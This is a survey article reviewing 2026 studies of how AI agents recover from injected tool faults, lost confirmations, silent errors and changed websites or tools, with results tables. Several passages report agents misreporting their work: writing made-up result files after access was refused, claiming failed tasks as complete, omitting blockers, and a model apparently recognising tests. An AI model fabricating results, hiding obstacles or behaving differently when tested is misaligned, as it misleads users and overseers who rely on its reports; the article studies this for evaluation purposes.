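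Timeouts and outdated data also need different remedies. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the harness of their weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B. Its passes rose from 3 to 10 out of 10 on timeouts but fell from 4 to 3 with outdated data. A harness can repeat a failed call the same way for any task, but to catch an outdated population figure, it would need a rule, written in advance, about how recent the data should be.

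### Why the scores don't belong on one scale

The tests sometimes reward opposite behaviour. When a tool denies permission, an agent passes in AgentCheck if it reports the denial and doesn't look for a workaround. In the test by Kaynar and colleagues, where another route always existed, the same report counted only as an honest failure. Each rule makes sense in its own test, but a cautious agent would do well in AgentCheck and badly in the other test.

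Scores also depend on how often the testers make tools fail. In the standard setting of Bench2Robust, each call has a 40% chance of a fault, up to a limit of five faults per run. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with lower rates for Qwen3-4B, which completes about 64% of the tasks without faults:

| Chance of a fault per call | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 21.6% |
| 20% | 35.3% |
| 10% | 49.0% |
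| 5% | 53.2% |

The same agent could therefore appear fragile or fairly robust, depending on the fault rate the testers chose. Chen and colleagues describe the 40% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail. A company that knew its own fault rate could use results like these, but only for similar tasks and a similar mix of faults.

### Artificial faults and superseded models

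The overall scores are a poor guide to real work, because the faults were invented and don't come from records of real failures in their natural proportions. That doesn't mean the tests are too hard. Zhu and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their silent faults to make them obvious to a human or an AI, and detectable by common sense, but agents without the warning still missed most of them. Subtler faults, such as a price that is 3% too low instead of a negative one, would be much harder to catch.

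The faults are also simpler than real ones, which favours the agents. Mazumder and Lia inject one fault at a time, and Zhu and colleagues leave out failures that set off further failures. In Bench2Robust, an announced fault always means nothing happened, so retrying is safe, unlike in the lost-confirmation case that *UndoBench* tests. Chen and colleagues warn that training for persistence could encourage excessive retrying.

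Artificial faults allow a controlled comparison. This is rarely possible with records of real failures, because nobody knows what the agent would have done if the tool had worked.

The age of the models is a more serious problem for forecasting. ToolMaze's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and AgentCheck mostly uses older ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. None of the 2026 tests described here includes a model from late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the strongest current agents recover. A short warning and modest training both had large effects, which suggests that developers could improve these scores quickly, though they might also overfit their agents to the published tests.

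A new run of ToolMaze would be most informative if it tested the new models with both the standard prompt and the one that tells them to be suspicious, each with and without faults. A model that caught silent faults under the standard prompt would no longer need the instruction to be suspicious. If it also accepted correct replies as often as before, it would have become better at telling faulty replies from correct ones, not just more cautious.

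## Checking that a recovery was real and that a failure was the agent's

When a run with an injected fault fails, the fault may not be the cause, and the agent may not be to blame. Suppose the confirmation for renewal 23 is lost and the customer pays twice. The agent may be unable to do this renewal even when everything works. The harness may have re-sent the charge itself, or the payment lookup may have been down, leaving the agent no way to find out that the first charge had gone through. Successful runs need checking too, just as patches that pass their tests do. Four sets of experiments from October and November 2026 help distinguish these cases.

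### Pairing each faulted run with a clean one

In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues start the clean run and the faulted run of each task from the same state, with the same random seed. Suppose a tester runs 20 such pairs:

| | Faulted run succeeds | Faulted run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean run succeeds** | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **Clean run fails** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The agent succeeds in 9 of the 20 faulted runs (45%), but three of its 11 failures are on tasks that it also failed without the fault. The conditional recovery rate therefore uses only the 16 pairs in which the clean run succeeded. The agent succeeds in the faulted run in 8 of those pairs, so the rate is 50%. Its ninth success is excluded because the clean run for that task failed. If C is 1 when a pair's clean run succeeds and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 when its faulted run succeeds and 0 otherwise, the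 rate is the sum of C × F divided by the sum of C.

A clean run can also succeed by luck. If an agent completes every task 80% of the time and the fault has no effect, the conditional recovery rate will be about 80%, as if the fault had caused one run in five to fail. Testers can correct for this by running the clean task twice and measuring how often a success repeats. In UndoBench the problem is small, because eight of the twelve test workflows never failed without a fault. Based on the clean success rates of all twelve, a harmless fault would have given a conditional recovery rate of about 94%.

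In the main study, where the fault was always a lost confirmation, the actual rate was only 46.7%. The clean run succeeded in 2,406 pairs (83.5% of the total), and the faulted run also succeeded in 1,124 of those.

### Duplicates that the model did not choose

The harness, not the models, decided whether to repeat a failed call, so the 46.7% does not measure the models' judgement. The harness followed one of three rules that Sah and colleagues had set in advance. The simplest rule re-sent the call up to three times after any error, and it duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. The replays by Trofimov and Novikov are better evidence of what agents do when they decide for themselves whether to repeat a call.

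The services mattered as much as the retry rule. With blind retries, the conditional recovery rate was 100% on three of the twelve workflows, 0% on five and between 40% and 65% on three. No clean run succeeded on the twelfth. Creating a release tag twice in the version control system Git does no harm, because Git rejects the second tag, but nothing stops a paging service from alerting an engineer twice. The same models would have had a much higher average recovery rate on a test with more services like Git.

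Sah and colleagues then tested two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and varied only the services. The harness attached a reference number to each call so that a service could recognise a repeat. The conditional recovery rate was 33.2% when only three of the twelve workflows used a service that checked the number, and 97.2%, with no duplicates, when all twelve did. The models had not become any better at recovering, since only the services had changed. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent had called any tool, because the company hosting the model returned an error or an invalid reply.

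With blind retries, the commercial models did worse than the 3- and 8-billion-parameter open models in the main study. Conditional recovery rates were 21.1% for Gemini and 21.9% for GLM, compared with 42.8% for the small models under the same rule. Gemini duplicated the action in 65.6% of trials and GLM in 51.3%. Because a fixed rule determined the decision in every case, these results don't show that stronger models recover less well. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only twelve workflows. For example, the 95% interval for Gemini's recovery rate runs from 3% to 44%.

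### The moment of the failure

To measure how much the timing of a failure matters, Sah and colleagues tested the commercial models on four workflows with failures at three different moments. They compared blind retrying with a rule that first checks whether the action has already happened:

| When the service fails | Conditional recovery, blind retry | Conditional recovery, check first |
|---|---|---|
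| Before the action | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through | 0% | 26% |
| After the action, with the confirmation lost | 43% | 75% |

When the interruption came halfway through, all the successes were on one workflow, which moves a website's traffic to a new version. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the harness skipped the second deployment and the agent could switch the traffic over. On the Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file behind. Every later attempt failed because no permitted action could remove the file, so finding out what had happened was not enough to recover.

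A test that uses only lost confirmations also rewards agents that never retry, because the action has always gone through. On seven of the twelve workflows in the main study, the check-first rule had no way to check, so it didn't retry, and it passed every trial whose clean run had succeeded. If the payment service had failed before charging the card, not retrying would have left the customer without a subscription. A fair test should include both payments that went through and payments that didn't, with the same error message, so that an agent can only do well by finding out what happened.

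### Advice or just another turn

When a harness detects that something is missing and sends the agent advice, it also gives the agent another turn, which may help by itself. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) separates the effect of the advice from that of the extra turn. The agents work in a real installation of GitLab, a platform where software teams store code and track problems as "issues". Each agent has to read some files, create one issue, write a report, leave everything else unchanged and verify the result. The prompt contains the exact text of the issue and the report, so the task tests execution rather than writing.

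A program then inspects the files and issues in GitLab instead of relying on the agent's answer. Gupta calls a run fully successful if GitLab is in the right state, the agent's final message has the right format, and the agent has taken the required steps, such as reading the files.

If an agent tries to finish before the task is complete, the harness can give it one more turn with either a neutral message or advice. The neutral message asks the agent to "take one more ordinary turn" and allows it to keep or revise its answer. The advice lists the unfinished steps, what the agent must not do, and when it may retry. It also tells the agent to report the task as incomplete if a required step stays blocked.

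An earlier experiment shows why the neutral message is necessary. GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 44 of 144 runs without an extra turn, in 89 with advice and in 93 with the neutral message. Without the neutral message for comparison, advice would have appeared to double the success rate. Even the neutral message gives the agent a hint, because it arrives only when something is unresolved. Part of its benefit was also chance, since 14 of the net gain of 49 successes came from runs in which the agent never received the message.

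In the main comparison, Gupta planned 216 matched pairs for each of three models. These are the results for the pairs in which both outcomes are known:

| Model | Known pairs | Only the advised run succeeded | Only the neutral run succeeded | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 | 2 | 20 | −8.33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 | 8 | 8 | 0.00 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 188 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 points |

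Most of the missing outcomes come from runs that infrastructure problems interrupted. Gupta treated these outcomes as unknown, not as agent failures, and calculated how much they could change the result. Over all planned pairs, the effect of advice on GPT-4.1 could be anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11 points, so the comparison doesn't show whether advice helped.

All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved rate limits, where GitLab refuses calls for a short time, in this case one or five seconds. Each time, after receiving the advice, the agent called none of the six tools it still had available and reported that the rate limit had prevented it from finishing. With the neutral message, the same model carried on. The most likely cause is the instruction to report blocked steps, but Gupta did not test it separately from the rest of the advice. The warning in ToolMaze also allowed agents to stop, but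 it helped because some of the tasks there were impossible. Gupta's nine tasks are variations on only three incidents, and if only the incidents count as independent cases, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

Gupta ran a similar comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model. Advice again worsened the result in 17 of 215 pairs and improved it in none, this time always during bursts of server errors. Gupta then revised the recovery policy so that the message also included information about which actions had gone through. With the new message, GPT-4o mini left GitLab in the right state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with the neutral message. On six further variations of the tasks, it succeeded in at least 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142.

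Under the revised policy, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, with or without advice. Advice cannot improve a perfect score, so these tasks are too easy to show whether it would help strong models with harder faults.

In this study's clean runs with the neutral message, GPT-4.1 left GitLab in the right state all 32 times but fully succeeded in only 17, because it skipped required reading and verification in the other 15. Without the clean runs, a reader might blame the faults for steps that the model often skips anyway.

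### The same error in a different place

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the error text the same and varied how it reached the model. The first version returned the error as the tool's reply, as a harness normally does. The second deleted the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's request. The third kept the failed call and put the same note after it in a new user message. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

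How the error was presented had a large effect on some models. When a service refuses permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool's reply, but in only 2% when a note replaced the failed call. When a note with the same wording followed the failed call in a new message, the model stopped every time. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem. Woo and colleagues tried adding "Do not call any tool again," but it still didn't stop in any of 60 attempts. When they moved the message to a new turn, it stopped in 59 of 60.

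For the other models, keeping the failed call in the conversation made almost no difference on average, but most did much better with a note than with the bare tool reply. After a temporary error in the tool's reply, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. When the error appeared in a note instead, without any advice, the same five acted correctly almost every time.

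Woo and colleagues then built the version with the new message, including advice for each kind of error, into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze tasks with announced faults, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3% to 43% when the announced faults were temporary. Kraishan's tasks showed no measurable gain. Those tasks continue over several turns, and one better decision may not be enough to change how they end.

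We can't tell from these results how much of the ToolMaze improvement came from the advice and how much from its position. But they mean a low recovery score can reflect how a harness formats errors. If two companies test their models in their own harnesses, the difference between the scores may have little to do with the models.

The software that runs the model can also cause failures that look like the agent's. On ToolMaze tasks without faults, Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% of runs in the software that Woo and colleagues used and 24% in llama.cpp, a popular alternative. Anyone who compared only the runs with faults would conclude that the model recovers much better in one program than in the other.

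The advice for temporary errors is that repeating the call should work. If a call succeeded but its confirmation was lost, following that advice would cause the same kind of duplicates that Sah and colleagues counted. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools in their controlled studies and recommend giving this advice only for calls that are safe to repeat.

### What the agent could have known

When a confirmation is lost, the agent sees an error, but when a tool falsely reports success, the agent may have no reason to doubt it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a tester can fairly say that an agent relied on a false value despite evidence against it. In one example, taken from an existing test in which agents serve simulated customers, a customer asks to change a flight. The tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. One agent tells the customer that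 the flight has changed and only afterwards rereads the reservation. Another rereads it first and sees the old flight, but still tells the customer that the flight has changed. Both statements are false, but only the second agent had seen evidence against what it said when it said it.

He and colleagues record two steps in each run. T_E is the step at which the agent can first see enough evidence to refute the false value, and T_S is the step at which it first uses the affected information in a message or tool call. An agent has relied on the false value despite timely evidence only if T_E comes before T_S.

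The evidence has to be sufficient to show the error, not just related to it. For example, an agent can't use a catalogue of a lamp's available colours to show that the colour on an order is wrong until it knows which product the order refers to. He and colleagues also included only cases in which the agent could have obtained the evidence in time with its normal tools.

For the flight changes that never happened, they analysed 141 runs by five models. In 101 of them, the agent relied on the false report of success. Forty-four of those agents saw the unchanged reservation at some point, but only 17 saw it before they first used the false report. The full results follow from the shares that He and colleagues give for each model:

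| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| After first using the report | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Most of the failures behind the overall rate of 72% came from not checking, rather than from ignoring evidence. Of the 101 agents that failed, 84 had seen nothing that contradicted the tool when they first relied on it. These failures are still the agent's, since it could have checked, but they call for a different remedy. A harness could reread every reservation after a change, with one extra call each time. This wouldn't help an agent that reads the old flight number and reports the new one anyway.

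The models differed mainly in whether they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro saw it in none of its 30 runs and relied on the report in all of them. Checking also depended on the tools. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

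In other cases, the agents had the evidence from the start. One fault changed the return date of a round trip so that it contradicted the outbound flight shown in the same reply. The agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. Missing evidence doesn't explain these failures, and rereading the reply would have helped only if the agent compared the two dates.

A score based on the agent's last message would have been misleading for the flight changes. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence too late, 26 no longer made the false claim at the end of the run. Of the 17 that saw it in time and still relied on the report, 14 were still making the claim. The score would have counted the 26 as good recoveries, even though they had already acted on the false report, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had changed, and withdrawing the claim doesn't change the flight. He and colleagues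 therefore want testers to report separately whether an agent avoided the error, whether it later corrected its statement and whether it repaired the effects.

Reading trajectories for these moments takes a lot of work, so testers will want to use a language model as a judge. He and colleagues compared several automated judges with human reviewers. They gave one judge instructions for recognising evidence against each fault. It wrongly marked the agent as having relied on the false value in 16 of 20 faulted runs where it hadn't, but in only 5 of 32 clean runs. The judge apparently detected that something was wrong in the faulted runs and attributed it to the agent. A judge like this would mark many successful recoveries as failures.

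### Whether the agent's report is true

To find false successes, a tester compares what the agent reported with what the oracle found. There are several ways to turn the result into a rate, and they can point in opposite directions. Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks with faults:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs, all reported as complete | 70 | 90 |
| Failed runs reported as failed | 18 | 2 |
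| Failed runs reported as complete | 12 | 8 |
| Share of failures reported as complete | 40% | 80% |
| Share of "complete" reports that are false | 15% | 8% |

Agent B is less likely to admit a failure, but a manager can trust its "complete" reports more because it fails less often. The manager can use the share of "complete" reports that are false to decide how much checking is necessary. The share of failures reported as complete is a better measure of how the agent behaves when it is stuck, which may matter more on harder work, where the agent will fail more often.

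The harness can also affect whether an agent reports failures truthfully. In a small experiment by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service and write a result file. When the service refused access, Qwen3-8B wrote a result file in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six. These results were made up, since neither agent had any data. When the harness instead put the error and the advice in a new message, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

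An agent can also leave out something important without claiming a false success. Suppose the price list for the renewals is missing, and the agent uses last year's prices. All 40 customers renew, the payments match the records, and the agent reports that 40 renewals are complete. The report is true, but it doesn't mention that the price list was missing, which the company needs to know.

Newer models are not necessarily better at this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Like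 the warning in ToolMaze, this suggests that the models can do better than they do by default.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", although an omission alone doesn't show intent to deceive. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that scores similar to the previous model's are reassuring, partly because such tests are likely to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which could be a particular problem for fault injection. A negative price or a tool that fails exactly once looks like a test, and an agent that suspects a test may check and report more carefully than it would in ordinary work.

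A test also has to leave the agent room to report obstacles. AgentFaultBench requires the final message to contain only the issue number, the location of the report and a statement that the agent has verified the result. An agent that got past a rate limit and finished the task therefore had nowhere to mention the rate limit. Testers who want to measure omissions should ask for a short summary in the agent's own words and decide beforehand which obstacles the summary has to include.

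### The minimum a recovery score should report

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 renewal tasks, each once without a fault and once with a lost confirmation. A single recovery rate would hide most of what happened, so the tester should report at least the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Clean control | The agent completed 85 of the 100 tasks without the fault. |
| Exposure to the fault | In 80 of those 85 tasks, the faulted run actually lost a confirmation. In the other five, the agent gave up before charging anyone. |
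| Final state | In 60 of the 80, all customer records were correct at the end. |
| Side effects | In 18 of those 60, a customer had paid twice. |
| Available evidence | In the 38 runs with wrong records or a double payment, the agent had seen that the first charge went through in 6, could have looked it up in 28 and had no way to find out in 4. |
| The agent's own account | The agent reported 25 of those 38 runs as complete. |

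A company could advertise a recovery rate of 75% from these results, because the customer records were correct in 60 of 80 runs. Counting runs with double payments as failures lowers the rate to 53% (42 of 80). Also counting the five runs in which the agent gave up early as failures lowers it to 49% (42 of 85).

The tester should look more closely at the four runs without available evidence before excusing the agent. The agent had no way to check whether the first charge had gone through, but it could tell that the outcome was uncertain. It could have left that payment alone, finished the other renewals and told the company which customer to check.

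## Experiments that change the interface or the surroundings

Suppose that after 13 renewals the payment service starts to require a price quote before each charge. Anyone who follows the new procedure can still use the service, but an agent that charges customers as it did before is refused however often it retries. This is a change rather than a breakage, because the environment still works, though no longer in the way the agent learned or was told.

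At first, an agent may not be able to tell a change from a temporary fault, because both can begin with a single failed call. An agent that drops a tool after one failure will cope well with changes but badly with short outages, and the reverse is true of one that always retries. Experiments on change therefore measure how soon an agent gives up a method that used to work, and whether it finds a working replacement.

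### When a different set of tools starts working

Psychologists have studied how people adapt to changed rules since the 1940s with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as matching colours, and learns only whether each choice was right. Then the rule changes without warning. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) applied the card test to models that can read images. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the idea to a long working session, where the agent's history is full of calls to tools that have since stopped working.

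Ye's agents arrange meetings for 90 turns, with a new request each turn. They have three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All 15 tools take the same inputs and differ only in their names and descriptions. Only one group works at a time, and the other two return a failure without an explanation. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye saves the session and continues it in three ways: group B keeps working (the control), group A works again, or group C works for the first time. After turn 65, the two sessions in which the working group changed each split into three again.

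Because the branches share the same history, any difference between them comes from the shift or from chance. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the other tools that the request needs, and does nothing forbidden, such as sending an email without permission. These are the shares of turns that agents completed between turns 41 and 65, over 16 runs per model:

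| Model | Group B keeps working | Group A works again | Group C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when they needed tools that had never worked before. The high scores after a return to group A are weaker evidence of adaptation, because an agent that never stopped using group A will also appear to have recovered. In one run, DeepSeek chose group A at the start and ignored both later shifts. After the shift to group C, it tried two tools and noted "All failed". It then took an afternoon time from a time-zone tool, although the user had asked for a morning, and drafted the email. It did the same for 25 turns.

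Most agents settled into a fixed routine within a few turns of a shift. MiMo and Gemini called the same combination of groups on every turn in 66% of the periods after a shift, DeepSeek in 50%, and GPT-5.5 in 9%. GPT-5.5 varied its calls but usually included the working group, and after the shift to group C it called all three groups on about half its turns.

Ye also scores how well an agent concentrates on the working tools, by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each shift. An agent that sends 80% of its calls there after one shift and 50% after the next scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14 after the shift to group C, although it completed 87% of the turns. A low score can therefore mean that the agent is using the wrong tools, or that it is using the right ones together with others. Calling extra tools as a precaution does little harm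 when they only look up free times, but if they were three payment tools, the customer might pay three times.

Some of the failures had causes other than sticking to an old habit. By the end of group B's period, DeepSeek was sending at least 80% of its calls to group B in 12 of the 16 runs. When it missed group C in those runs, it always went back to group B. MiMo had concentrated on group B in only two runs, so most of its trouble with group C can't come from sticking to group B too long. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to check what the agent was doing just before the change.

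Instructing agents to keep using the tool that last succeeded, and to switch groups as soon as it failed, raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models barely improved. The instruction gives the agent the right strategy for this test, but it would be bad advice for a payment call whose confirmation got lost. A clearer error message, "temporarily unavailable", made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though Ye tried it in only a few runs. Perhaps the wording didn't help because it suggests that waiting would fix the problem.

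The pattern was similar in a second harness, again with few runs. In Ye's six runs of Claude Opus 4.8, the model completed 99% of turns after the shift to group C, mostly by calling several groups.

### Websites that look or work differently

A web agent has to cope with both broken pages and redesigned ones. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) added problems to existing benchmarks with a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the website and can alter it. The proxy replaced a page with a network or server error, or delayed the scripts that made the page's buttons work. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites of their own with 149 tasks, and ran each task once normally and under six altered conditions.

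| Test and change | When it comes | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAREX: network error | During the run | 12%, 17%, 42% | 4%, 5%, 2% |
| WAREX: server error | During the run | 12%, 17%, 42% | 5%, 7%, 30% |
| StressWeb: extra and misleading page code | Before the run | 54% | 50% |
| StressWeb: distorted layout | Before the run | 54% | 46% |
| StressWeb: clicks and text entries that fail at random | During the run | 54% | 46% |
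| StressWeb: pop-up windows | During the run | 54% | 43% |
| StressWeb: double click required, with a notice | Before the run | 54% | 31% |
| StressWeb: double click required, no notice | Before the run | 54% | 26% |

The three WAREX figures are the success rates of agents using GPT-4o on the benchmarks WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager. The StressWeb figures are the share of checkpoints (such as reaching the right page) passed, averaged over eight models, rather than the share of tasks completed.

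WAREX mainly tests breakage, which agents can usually get past by refreshing the page. They often didn't refresh. On WebArena they took about three steps after a network or server error was added and then gave up, compared with 13 steps in clean runs. Telling them to refresh raised their success rate under network errors from 3.7% to 7.1% on WebArena, but on REAL the rate fell slightly, from 4.5% to 3.6%. WAREX includes only one change to a site's content, a pop-up offering free bitcoin with a button that leads to a different website. The GPT-4o agent clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks. Some agents then continued the task on the wrong site, for example by searching it for a laptop.

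The double-click condition in StressWeb is a better example of change. A single click, which would normally open an item, only selects it, so repeating it doesn't help. In the random-failure condition, 35% of actions fail, and repeating a failed action often works. The agents scored 28 points lower with the new click rule and 8 points lower with random failures. Computer science students completed all of the same tasks, but random failures slowed them more than the new click rule did. Once they had worked out the rule, it added almost no steps. They averaged 7.7 steps with it, compared with 7.0 normally and 10.3 with random failures.

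Many agents never worked it out. Without the notice, the models used an average of 82 to 98 of the 100 steps allowed. They also overreported success, and in the worst case an agent claimed 5.3 times as many completed tasks as it had completed. Even written instructions on the page to double-click raised the average by only five points.

However, the click rule was different from the start, so the agents had learned to single-click in training rather than during the run. The result shows how poorly they corrected a mistaken expectation, but not how they would react if a site changed halfway through a task. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and current ones may do much better.

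### Real versions of the same site

StressWeb's changes are artificial, and few real sites would suddenly require a double click. *WebEvolve* (Ge, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses successive versions of a site. It is a progress report on a student project and covers one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Each run uses a single version, chosen in advance.

| Site | Success rate from oldest to newest version |
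|---|---|
| Linkding, a bookmark manager | 82%, 86%, 86%, 86% |
| SimpleWiki, an encyclopedia | 79%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Mock-up of Amazon | 50%, 75%, 63%, 50% |
| Mock-up of TikTok | 70%, 100%, 94%, 100% |

Every version is a normal site, so there is no clean condition to compare against. Success did not fall steadily as the sites got newer, and the oldest version was the hardest on three of the four sites. This could be because training prepares a model better for recent designs, but the older versions may simply be harder to use.

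The Linkding results show why testers should look at individual tasks. The difference between 82% and 86% is one task out of 22. The agent also failed every task in the same three categories on all four versions, so those failures don't show how it handles change. On the Amazon mock-up, one recorded failure was the tester's mistake. The agent reached the shopping cart, but the oracle expected the word "basket" in the page's address and the mock-up used a different word. Testers have to update the oracle when the site changes, or they will mistake outdated checks for an agent's failure to adapt.

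### Surroundings that move on their own

The tests so far change the tools or pages an agent works through. In others, events happen whether or not the agent acts. In the grid game by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, the agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees only the 25 cells around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Certain tiles follow a hidden rule. If the agent touches one while its energy is high, it gets a key fragment half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too. Every 50 steps, the game can also move the agent elsewhere.

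Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of games on a 6 × 6 grid and 38% on a 10 × 10 grid, while GPT-5.2 won 48% and 26%. But the main experiment has no control games without the changes, so these rates don't show how much the changes hurt performance. Many successful runs also ended before much had changed. On the small grid, GPT-5 mini's wins took an average of 23 steps, and the first shift in conditions came at step 25. The agent's own abilities changed at step 100, later than the average win for every model on every grid, except for one weak model that won almost no games. The agents also had to notice less on their own than they would in real use, because the prompt warned them that the environment could shift and a log announced some of the shifts.

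Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one factor at a time in smaller experiments. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when they moved it to another place every ten steps, perhaps because it saw more of the map without walking. A disturbance does not always make a task harder, so a tester can't assume that an agent which does well under disturbance has adapted to it. They ran only five games per setting, though, so the high win rate could be luck.

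*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is closer to office work. It simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, in which messages arrive and time passes while the model is thinking. In one task, the agent arranges a property viewing with the user's friend and has to update the calendar if the friend replies with another time. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 40% of these "adaptability" tasks and 69% of the tasks that only required a long series of actions. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the mid-task changes alone. In the example, the user also tells the agent in advance what to do if the friend suggests another time, and following that instruction is easier than working out the right response.

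Gaia2 also shows that an agent can understand a change and still react too late. The same GPT-5 model solved none of the tasks with deadlines, such as ordering a cab if colleagues haven't answered within three minutes. When Froger and colleagues paused the clock while the model generated its reply, it solved 34%. A faster model, or a harness that handled simple deadlines without the model, might have fixed much of the problem.

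Sometimes an agent should wait rather than act. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, describes a Microsoft benchmark of 100 tasks on ten simulated websites. In one task, the agent watches a music feed and likes a song with "subway" in its lyrics when it appears. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends after ten minutes. Without these tasks, an agent could score well by declaring success just before the end.

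Maldaner and colleagues had each model wait either by pausing for a fixed time and looking again or by using a tool that monitors the page and calls the model only when something new appears. With the monitoring tool, GPT-5.4 passed 75% of all tasks. When it could only pause, it passed 70% of the tasks in which the event never happened, while every other combination of model and tool passed at least 95% of those tasks. In some of the failures, it searched once, reported that it hadn't found what it was looking for, and stopped.

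The difference was larger on longer tasks. When Maldaner and colleagues extended the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 with the watching tool, at a median cost of $0.48 per task, and 56 with pauses, at $4.65. So on long tasks, some of an agent's apparent ability to wait comes from its harness. But these scores are not recovery rates, because the agents know what event to expect and only have to wait for it. An agent whose payment service is closed for the night has a harder decision, because nobody has told it to wait.

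### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent can work out unfamiliar rules. Its games are played on a grid of coloured cells and have at least six levels each. The agent gets no instructions or goal, so it has to work out what counts as winning by trying things and seeing what happens. Scoring is based on the number of actions, according to *VISTA* (2026), a study of a harness for these games. An agent gets full credit for a level if it needs no more actions than first-time human players, less if it needs more, and none if it doesn't finish.

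In March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. Its best result was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning. An agent on a long task likewise has to remember the new rules it works out.

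The early scores may have understated how well models could infer rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the games in text, as closely as their spatial puzzles allowed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. Some of the original difficulty therefore probably came from perceiving the grid.

These games measure how well an agent learns new rules much more than how well it recovers. Later levels add rules and combine them with the old ones, but what the agent has already learned generally stays useful, and nothing changes between its actions. The agent has to correct its own wrong guesses, which is part of recovery. But it starts out knowing that it doesn't know the rules, whereas an agent that has completed 13 renewals has good reason to think it knows how the next one will work. To test recovery, a game would have to keep a rule the same for several levels and then reverse it without warning.

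The ARC-AGI-3 scores still matter for judging the older experiments. A model that can master an unexplained game in fewer actions than a person needs could probably work out that a website requires a double click, once it suspected that the rule was different. StressWeb's results from 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to how well the best current agents diagnose a change. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how quickly those agents would suspect a change.

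### When the user changes the goal

A change in what the user wants can also make an agent's plan obsolete. Suppose the user writes after renewal 24 that the agent should skip customers in Canada. The agent needs a new plan, but the user has told it what changed. If the payment service had instead stopped accepting Canadian cards, the new plan might be much the same, but the agent would first have to find out why the charges were failing.

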